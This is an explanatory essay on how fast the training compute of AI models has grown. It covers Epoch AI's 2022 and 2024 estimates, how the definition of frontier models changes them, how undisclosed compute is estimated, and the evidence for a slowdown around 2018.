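Some readers doubted the separation from the start. When Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on LessWrong, the commenter StellaAthena objected that they seemed to have relabeled the most expensive models of each year. She asked why the group left out GShard and Switch, two huge Google models. Jaime Sevilla replied that the selection was half intuition and half convenience, and that either model could reasonably be included or left out. He stood by the separation because a single trend explained the jumps around 2016 less well, but he granted that the other interpretation was not entirely unreasonable.

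He and his co-authors later tried lower cutoffs and found similar growth rates, so their result does not depend on one particular threshold. But any rule that picks out the models with the most compute for their time will produce two groups at different levels, so this check does not show that the groups are really distinct.

The estimate of about six months holds under either interpretation. Without the very large models, the doubling time for 2010 to 2022 is still 5.6 months, with an almost unchanged interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months.

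In the announcement, Sevilla and colleagues advised readers to double the timelines of any analysis that had relied on OpenAI's rate. The revised doubling time of 5.6 months is only about 1.6 times OpenAI's 3.4 months, so a thousandfold increase in compute, or ten doublings, takes 56 months instead of 34. Doubling the timelines also does not account for the fact that OpenAI's rate covers only the largest runs, while the 2022 rate covers notable models of all sizes.

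## The 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year

Sevilla and colleagues had based their estimate of growth in training compute for the very largest models on only about twenty such models. In May 2024 Epoch AI published a new analysis using 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, who wrote it, concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, both among notable models and at the frontier. Sevilla discussed the analysis later that year on the AXRP podcast, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024).

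### Rates for notable models, frontier models and companies

| Models | Period | Annual growth factor (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5 to 10.2) | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x (3.8 to 6.1) | 5.2 months |
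| Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x (4.8 to 10.1) | 4.2 months |

The estimate for notable models is slightly below the 2022 paper's 4.4x/year, but each figure lies within the other's interval. In 2024, Epoch AI did not yet use training cost to decide which models were notable, so the later rule that counts expensive models as notable cannot have raised this estimate.

After allowing for the switch from 95% to 90% intervals, the interval shrank by only about a fifth, although having more than three times as many models would be expected to shrink it by almost half. The larger sample is also more scattered. In cross-validation, the trend line's root-mean-square error for notable models is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. The scatter in the 2022 data was a little over one order of magnitude. The larger database probably contains a higher share of small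 models, which would explain the difference.

Epoch AI also fitted a line to only the notable models released since the 2022 paper's data ended. Their training compute grew 4.4x/year, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the trend had held. The evidence for that is thin, because two years of data gave an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. At the low end compute doubles every 20 months, while the high end matches the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI reported in 2018.

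Frontier models lie much closer to their trend line, typically differing from it by a factor of about seven. This is why their interval is narrow even though the sample is smaller. The two Go programs that distorted OpenAI's period, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, barely affect this estimate because they came out near the middle of the fourteen years. Growth is 5.26x/year with them and 5.30x/year without. They have a larger effect on the growth rate after 2018, which Epoch AI put at 4.2x/year without them.

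For the company trends, Epoch AI used only models that ranked among the ten largest their own developer had released so far. It counted Google Brain and DeepMind as one company throughout, although they merged only in 2023. It left out Anthropic, which was newer and had released too few models. (The text of the analysis describes Meta's interval as 90% and the summary table as 80%.)

The company rates are compatible with 5x/year, but they are too imprecise to establish it. OpenAI's interval covers doubling times from 3.6 to nine months. Using only OpenAI's main GPT models raises the estimate to 10.9x/year, but the interval runs from 4x to 63x because the sample has only five models. Epoch AI preferred the wider sample and noted that a trend that slows over time would fit the five GPT models better than a constant growth rate.

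Google DeepMind had recently released Gemini Ultra, then one of the largest language models, and Epoch AI checked whether it marked an acceleration. BIC clearly favors a trend with a break in early 2018 over a simple exponential, by 26 points for a kinked exponential, whose two parts must meet, and by 34 for a discontinuous fit, whose parts need not. But growth after the break is 3.5x/year in the kinked fit and 5.2x/year in the discontinuous one, so whether the company appears to have sped up or slowed down depends on which fit is used. Both also predict models left out of the fitting slightly worse than the simple exponential does. Epoch AI therefore kept the single rate of 4.9x/year, which Gemini Ultra fits well enough.

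### How the definition of the frontier changes the result

The frontier estimate depends heavily on what counts as a frontier model. Epoch AI applied the 2022 paper's rule to the 2024 data, using its cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations above the average, and got growth of 3.7x/year, with an interval from 3.4x to 4.0x. The running top ten gives 5.3x/year on the same data. The two intervals do not overlap, because a bootstrap measures how much the result varies between samples, not between definitions. Over ten years, the faster rate produces about 36 times as much growth.

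Changing the settings within either rule makes little difference to the result, though this doesn't show which rule is better. Setting N anywhere from 5 to 20 in the top-N rule gives growth of 5.15x to 5.44x per year. In the 2022 data, lowering the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations lengthened the doubling time of the largest models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Three models from the start of the deep learning boom show how the rules differ. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's current table of models released since 2010, and the ranks count only models in that table. The cutoff is the compute that would put a model 0.76 standard deviations above the average of all models released within two years before or after it.

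| Model | Training compute | Rank at release | Cutoff under the 2022 rule | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM LM, a language model (September 2012) | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 8th | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Top ten only |
| AlexNet (September 2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2nd | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Top ten only |
| DistBelief NNLM, a Google language model (January 2013) | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1st | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Both rules |

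LSTM LM used less compute than the average model of its time, but it counts as a frontier model under the top-ten rule because only seven earlier models in the table used more. AlexNet used less than half the compute needed to meet the 2022 cutoff, even though only one earlier model in the table used more.

AlexNet misses the cutoff because the 2022 rule compares a model with those from the two years after it as well as the two years before. In a fast-growing field, the later models are mostly larger and raise the average. The cutoff nearly doubles in the three weeks between LSTM LM and AlexNet, largely because a few big models from September 2014 enter the two-year window. The top-ten rule compares a model only with earlier ones.

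The rules also select very different shares of models over the whole period. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the rule that selects models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average always selects about the top 22%. These models stay about equally far above the average, so their trend runs roughly parallel to the trend for all notable models. That is why the rule gives 3.7x/year, fairly close to the 4.1x/year for all notable models.

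Models that ranked among the ten largest at release make up a much larger share of early models than of later ones. In the current table, all of the first 21 models, up to August 2013, ranked that high, though models from before 2010, which the table omits, might displace a few of the smallest. Only 37 of the 156 models released from 2018 to 2021 (24%) did. A line through the running top ten therefore runs from typical early models to unusually large later ones.

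This shift is large enough to explain most of the gap between frontier and notable models. The two groups were identical up to August 2013, but in 2021 the frontier models had a geometric mean of 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40 times the mean for all models released that year. Between 2010 and May 2024, the ratio of the frontier trend line to the notable-model trend line grew by a factor of about 30, which is close to that 40-fold difference.

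Training compute for the ten largest models did grow 5.3x/year, but the developers of the largest models did not necessarily increase their compute that fast every year. Part of the rise comes from the growth of the field, as more teams trained notable models and the largest ten stood further above the rest. Missing data could also inflate the rate. If Epoch AI's database lacks some large models from the early 2010s, the frontier line starts too low and rises too steeply.

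Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule because it is simpler, is less affected by outliers and models with little compute, and better matches Epoch's intuition about which models belong to the frontier. The last reason is fairly weak, since the 2022 cutoff also came from intuition. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give the stronger reason that a ranking only requires researchers to have found the largest models, whereas averages and percentiles also depend on how many small models they happened to collect.

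Cottier and colleagues compared several rules for selecting models in their study of training costs. Most gave similar trends, but a rule that chose models by their distance above the trend left out many early models and made growth look slower. This supports the same explanation for the difference in compute growth, although they measured cost in dollars, not compute, and their data start in late 2015.

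*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses another definition. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. (Epoch AI's footnote describes this as "within 10%" of the record, which could be read as a far stricter rule.) Each new record immediately raises the threshold. If AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, as OpenAI estimated, no later model in Epoch AI's current table would have qualified until September 2019, almost two years afterwards.

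The change of definition also explains part of the apparent contradiction with the 2022 paper, which estimated that compute for the largest models grew only 2.3x/year from 2016 to early 2022. The 2022 paper's rule gives 3.7x/year when applied to the 2024 data for 2010 to May 2024, and the top-ten rule gives 5.3x/year. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, the new rule accounts for a little over two-fifths of the increase from 2.3x to 5.3x, and the longer period and added models account for the rest.

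### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI also tested its rates by working forward from an old model to more recent ones. It started with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The targets were the two largest models for which Epoch AI had estimates in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the prediction after t years is

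C = 3 × 10²³ × gᵗ.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 2.8 years after GPT-3. Growth of 4x/year over that time multiplies GPT-3's training compute by 4^2.8 ≈ 49, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while growth of 5x/year gives 2.7 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, at 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's 2018 trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, means almost ten doublings in 2.8 years and predicts about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 times Epoch AI's estimate.

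| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x/year | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4x/year | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5x/year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6.9x/year | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 11.5x/year (3.4-month doubling) | 28 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

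The calculation also works in reverse. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 4.5x/year, and growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra about 4.3x/year.

The result does not depend much on GPT-3 as the starting point. AlphaStar, from October 2019, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x/year from that point predicts 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 5x/year predicts 2.5 × 10²⁵.

This check can rule out the 2018 rate, but it cannot distinguish 4x from 5x growth a year. The 4x and 5x predictions for GPT-4's compute differ by less than a factor of two, and Epoch AI had to estimate the actual compute without official figures. Growth since GPT-3 would be 6.6x a year if the true figure were three times higher than the estimate, and 3.0x a year if it were three times lower. The estimate would have to be 14 times too low for the 2018 rate, a 3.4-month doubling time, to hold.

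The agreement is also partly circular, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models Epoch AI used to calculate its rates. For a fairer test, Epoch AI refitted its trends using only models released up to June 2020, which a forecaster could have known about when GPT-3 came out. Up to then, training compute had grown 3.2x/year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x/year for frontier models (interval 5.9x to 8.0x).

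These earlier rates give a much less certain forecast. The lower one predicts less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the higher one predicts more than three times GPT-4's estimated compute. For Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the two predictions differ by a factor of 15. Epoch AI considered the predictions reasonably consistent with the actual models, since the models fall between them. Growth of 4.7x/year, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would have predicted GPT-4 almost exactly, but the 2020 data gave no reason to choose the midpoint. Someone forecasting the largest runs would more naturally have used the higher, frontier rate and overshot.

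Grok 4, from July 2025, is a better test of the 2024 rates because it came too late to influence them. Its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Starting from GPT-3's training compute, growth of 4x/year would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that date, and 5x/year would give 1.1 × 10²⁷, so growth over these five years was about 4.3x/year.

### Why Epoch AI recommends 4-5x, and what the range hides

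Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year because several calculations gave similar rates. Training compute had grown 4.1x a year for notable models since 2010 and 4.2x a year for frontier models since about 2018. It had grown about 5x a year for the top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for the largest language models since mid-2020. Notable language models as a whole had grown faster, at more than 9x a year since 2017. Rates of 4x and 5x also reproduced the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The rounded range covers most of these results without implying that the rate is known to one decimal place.

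The agreement among these calculations is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because nearly all of them include the same few models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If Epoch AI has overestimated GPT-4's compute, the rates for notable models, frontier models, language models and OpenAI are all slightly too high.

Epoch AI did not attach a probability to the 4-5x range, so it is not a confidence interval. Some of Epoch AI's own estimates fall outside it, including 5.3x/year for frontier models since 2010 and 7.1x/year for Meta. Frontier models fit the range only if one uses their slower growth since 2018, and Epoch AI said the details of that slowdown were sensitive to several choices in the analysis.

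Adding the models released between June 2020 and May 2024 raises the estimate for notable models from 3.2x to 4.1x per year and lowers the estimate for frontier models from 6.9x to 5.3x. Growth in training compute may therefore have sped up for notable models and slowed at the frontier, which a single range doesn't show.

Epoch AI could not rule out such an acceleration. In its kinked exponential fit for notable models, training compute has grown 5.6x per year since December 2018, but a simple exponential fits slightly better by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The interval for the recent growth rate runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year. The upper limit is implausibly high because some bootstrap samples put the break in late 2023, leaving only a few months of models for estimating the final slope.

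The width of the range hardly matters for short forecasts. After two years, growth of 5x/year produces 1.6 times as much compute as growth of 4x/year, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates for a single model. The ratio rises to about three after five years and more than nine after ten. Epoch AI offered 4-5x/year as a baseline for future growth, to be adjusted for possible bottlenecks and accelerations. Even before those adjustments, a ten-year forecast is uncertain by almost an order of magnitude.

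## Estimating compute when developers do not disclose it

Developers of the largest models now rarely publish their training compute, or the parameter and token counts that outsiders could use to calculate it. Epoch AI's recent estimates of compute growth therefore depend on indirect evidence, such as the size of a cluster and how long it ran, a remark about cost, or a model's test scores.

### From chips, dollars and test scores to FLOP

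Epoch AI knew more about the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, than about the model. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The training run probably went from May to September 2024, for 90 to 165 days. The ranges for chips and days both span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

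Epoch AI used these figures to estimate what the run cost, but they also give a rough figure for its compute. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the result is

63,000 × (122 × 86,400 s) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The low ends of the two ranges would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high ends would give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists the model at 2.1 × 10²⁶, which matches the middle of both ranges if the chips ran at 32% of their peak speed.

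Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the training cost. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $40 million would pay for 20 million H100-hours, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

When there is no useful information about hardware or cost, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach the same score. To check the curves, it holds back some of the scores and sees whether the results remain reasonable.

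This works best in the middle of a curve. On a hypothetical benchmark, models might score 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 82% at 10²⁵ and 95% at 10²⁶. Raising a model's score from 50% to 52% would increase its estimated compute by 13%, but raising it from 95% to 97% would more than double the estimate. Near the top of the scale, a few badly written questions could change the estimate by that much, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks.

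The method also assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family for comparison. If the developer has found a better training method, the estimate will be too high.

Some estimates come from comparing a model with related models. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had used about as much training compute as GPT-4. Because Opus 4 was larger and newer, Epoch AI put it between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and chose 1.5 × 10²⁶, noting that the model might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Such estimates are weak evidence of whether growth has continued, because they partly assume that a new model resembles its contemporaries.

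### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI intends its accuracy grades as 90% confidence intervals. It grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative, meaning accurate to within a factor of 31, because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range is above the estimate for Grok 4. But Epoch AI gives each model one grade for compute, parameter count and dataset size together, based on whichever is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than its grade suggests.

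The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, relies largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. In one of them, xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a developer rewards the model for reaching certain goals, such as solving a problem.

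The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 gives an amount for Grok 4 only if the amount for Grok 3 is known. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, which is 1.5 × 10²⁶ less than Grok 4. If both models used the same pretraining compute, this difference is nine times the compute Grok 3 used for reinforcement learning. Grok 4 would then have used about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a third of its total.

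Whether a developer counts operations or chip-hours also matters, because chips do much less arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning. In their study of Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, so even researchers who regularly estimate these figures have little evidence to base them on.

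Utilisation may also have risen over time. Epoch AI has utilisation figures for only 22 of the models in its frontier analysis, and utilisation among those models rose by about 1.1x/year, with a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. If researchers missed a rise of that size, true compute growth of 5x/year would look like 4.5x/year.

### The rates published in 2025 and 2026

The September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4x/year since 2010. On the page for that trend, Epoch AI also reports a regression on 428 models that gives 4.7x/year, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. It does not explain the difference. The 4.4x rate lies inside the interval, but over five years the 4.7x rate produces about 40% more growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 4.6x/year for its projections.

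Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x/year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. The rate was still 5x/year in the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which tracks the five largest models instead of the ten in the usual definition of the frontier. Both rates are close to the 4-5x/year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

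The unchanged estimate of 5x/year is weak evidence about growth in 2026. According to the dashboard, compute along the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x/year, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, so a trend line starting in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025. If the line continued to November 2026, the rise would be more than 50,000-fold. The 10,000 figure is rounded, but it suggests that the data behind the growth rate end well before the update.

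Three large models from 2025 allow a check that starts from GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, the two ends of the 2024 range predict the following:

| Model | Prediction at 4x/year | Prediction at 5x/year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
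| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Grok 4's compute exactly matches the prediction of 4x/year growth from GPT-4, but this is partly luck. If GPT-4 used a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, growth between the two models was 6.4x/year, and if it used three times as much, growth was 2.5x/year. Like the check from GPT-3, this comparison is too imprecise to distinguish 4x/year from 5x/year.

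### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-2 used about 110 times as much compute as GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, gives a lower figure for pretraining, 10²⁷ FLOP.

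GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used a tenth of that or less. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Yafah Edelman and her colleagues give no figure for GPT-5 but conclude that GPT-4.5 very likely used more.

In their explanation, most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training (all training after pretraining). Around September 2024, researchers developed new reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning models". With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost much less. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%, while tripling pretraining almost triples it.

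Epoch AI estimated that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. The estimate comes from limited data, and the saving depends on the benchmark. A saving this large would also make benchmark-based compute estimates less reliable, because curves fitted to older models could overestimate a reasoning model's training compute by up to a factor of ten.

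The savings explain how OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and built an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. In reinforcement learning the model has to work through the training tasks itself, which is slow and expensive for a large model, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, but Epoch AI is less sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a larger one.

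Post-training will not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the example with 100 units of pretraining and one of post-training, the two stages would be equal after eight months. After a year, post-training would take 1,000 units, and tripling that would nearly triple the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It added that shortages of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

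Even before GPT-5, the best models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x/year over that period would mean 56 times as much. This doesn't contradict the 5x rate, which describes the largest training runs, but it means a forecaster can't use that rate to infer how much compute the best model of a given year needed.

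### What happens when the newest models have no estimate

Epoch AI leaves models without a compute estimate out of its regression. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a known training compute. The estimated growth rate will be too high if the missing models are mostly small recent ones, and too low if they are mostly the newest and largest.

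An invented dataset shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose the compute trend grows 4x/year and developers release two models each year, one with ten times the trend's compute and one with a tenth of it. Suppose the developers of the larger models then stop publishing details.

| Missing estimates | Six years of data | Eleven years of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0x/year (6.0 months) | 4.0x/year (6.0 months) |
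| Larger model of the last year | 3.2x/year (7.1 months) | 3.8x/year (6.3 months) |
| Larger models of the last two years | 2.6x/year (8.8 months) | 3.5x/year (6.6 months) |

Growth does not slow in this example, but omitting two of the twelve models lengthens the fitted doubling time by almost three months. Even a poor estimate would distort the trend less than no estimate, which is a good reason to include speculative ones. If a researcher included the last large model in the six-year dataset but estimated its compute ten times too low, the fitted rate would be 3.4x/year, closer to the true rate than the 3.2x/year from leaving it out.

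Epoch AI's table of notable models does not include GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, Claude Opus 4 or any Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro. After Grok 4, it lists seven models, ending with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Qwen3-Max is the largest of these, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3% of Grok 4's compute. The geometric mean of the seven is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-4 more than two years earlier.

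The table has no estimate for any frontier model from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 therefore remains untested. In September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

If training runs had kept growing 4-5x/year after Grok 4, the largest would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. If Grok 4 was still the largest, growth since GPT-4 had averaged only 2.5x/year. The published estimates are consistent with either a slowdown or much larger models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate.

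### What a final training run leaves out

Even complete data on final training runs would leave out most research computing. Denain and Wu attribute a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending, roughly $480 million, to final runs. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. It used 63,000 chips for 122 days, or about 180 million chip-hours, which cost some $370 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The $5 billion total for OpenAI's R&D compute is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the cost was spread over four years, the total was $7 billion and final training runs took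 about 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the full cost, final runs took 12% of the total. Under all of these assumptions, most of the compute spending went to experiments and other research.

The shares for the two Chinese companies also depend on a few uncertain figures. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not subtract what MiniMax spent on research for those models.

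A company's final-run compute is its total R&D compute multiplied by the share that goes to final runs, so changes in that share affect how fast final-run compute grows. If the total grows 4x in a year while the share falls from 20% to 10%, final-run compute only doubles. Growth in training compute would then slow sharply even though the company's research was expanding as fast as before.

OpenAI's research computing probably grew in 2025, even though its flagship model that year used less training compute than the one before. Epoch AI projected that the company's R&D compute spending would grow 1.8x that year, and it estimates that chip performance per dollar has been rising about 1.5x per year. If OpenAI's cost per operation fell at the same rate, its research computing grew about 2.7x.

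It is becoming harder to decide what counts as part of a final training run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. If the larger model's training run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller model's used 2 × 10²⁵, including both makes the smaller model's total 11 times as large.

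## The evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018

People who say that training compute growth slowed around 2018 may mean any of three things. There is good evidence that the largest single run stopped getting larger for a few years. There is fairly good evidence that compute for the leading models as a group began to grow more slowly, though the size and date of the change are uncertain. There is little evidence that growth has kept slowing ever since.

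### The record after AlphaGo Zero

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and pointed out that growth had stalled. By his count, the compute of the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once in the next three years. He estimated that OpenAI's trend line was about 100 times above GPT-3's training compute. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero gives a wider gap, about 400-fold by the time GPT-3 came out in May 2020.

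Lyzhov's result depends mainly on two models, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large jump in compute. Any measurement that starts right after such a jump will show slow growth. Over the whole period from 2015 to 2021, his figures give nearly eleven doublings, or about one every seven months.

The record for training compute often rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's current table of models, the record rose by only a fifth in the 14 months after GPT-3. It then rose more than fivefold in about three weeks, when Google published FLAN 137B in September 2021.

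Other developers kept scaling up while the largest training run grew little. In the same table, the compute used to train the tenth-largest model to date rose from 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in late October 2017 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at the end of May 2020. That is almost a 40-fold increase, or about 4x/year, while the largest run grew only 1.5-fold by Lyzhov's estimate. Slow growth in the largest run is therefore weak evidence that growth had slowed across the leading models as a group.

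The length of the stall depends on AlphaGo Zero's training compute, and published estimates of it differ widely. OpenAI estimated 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which GPT-3 exceeded in 2020. The 2022 dataset had a higher figure, slightly above GPT-3's, so AlphaGo Zero kept the record until August 2021. Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate, and 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Master.

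The likely reason is that the new figure leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data. DeepMind updated the program's final network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions each. A forward pass through the network's 80 main layers takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the updates alone took

3 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) × (3.1 × 10⁶) × 2,048 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This matches the table. The gap between the two estimates would then be a difference in definition, since OpenAI's total includes the self-play games.

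The current figures still show a stall in the record for training compute, but it starts earlier. Google's neural translation system set the record in September 2016 with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and three years later the record was only 1.3 times as high, at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight months after that, GPT-3 used 36 times as much. The record had grown about 9x/year in the four years before the stall, so the fast early growth does not depend on AlphaGo Zero either. The start of the stall is less certain, because OpenAI's similar estimate for the translation system includes a guess that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

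### Very large and record-setting models

Larger samples give better evidence about growth rates than the record alone. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for their 16 large-scale models, dating from September 2015 to early 2022, doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1 months), or grew 2.3x/year. Compute for ordinary models doubled in just under six months. But this is a difference between two groups of models, and the large-scale group includes none from before September 2015, so its growth can't be compared with an earlier period.

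In an appendix, the researchers split the large-scale models at the release of AlphaZero in December 2017. Training compute doubled every 3.0 months among the seven earlier models (interval 2.1 to 3.5) and every 8.7 months among the fifteen later ones (interval 5.4 to 14.6). Growth therefore fell from 16x/year to 2.6x/year, and the intervals for the two doubling times do not overlap.

The fast growth measured before 2018 may reflect only DeepMind's rapid scaling of its Go programs. The earlier period begins with AlphaGo Fan, the company's first strong Go program, and as many as five of the period's seven models could be successive versions of it. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Fan at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1.6 × 10²³. If both figures are right, compute doubled every 2.8 months between the two programs. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower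 growth of large-scale models might be noise, and they wrote in their online summary that it was hard to be certain without more data.

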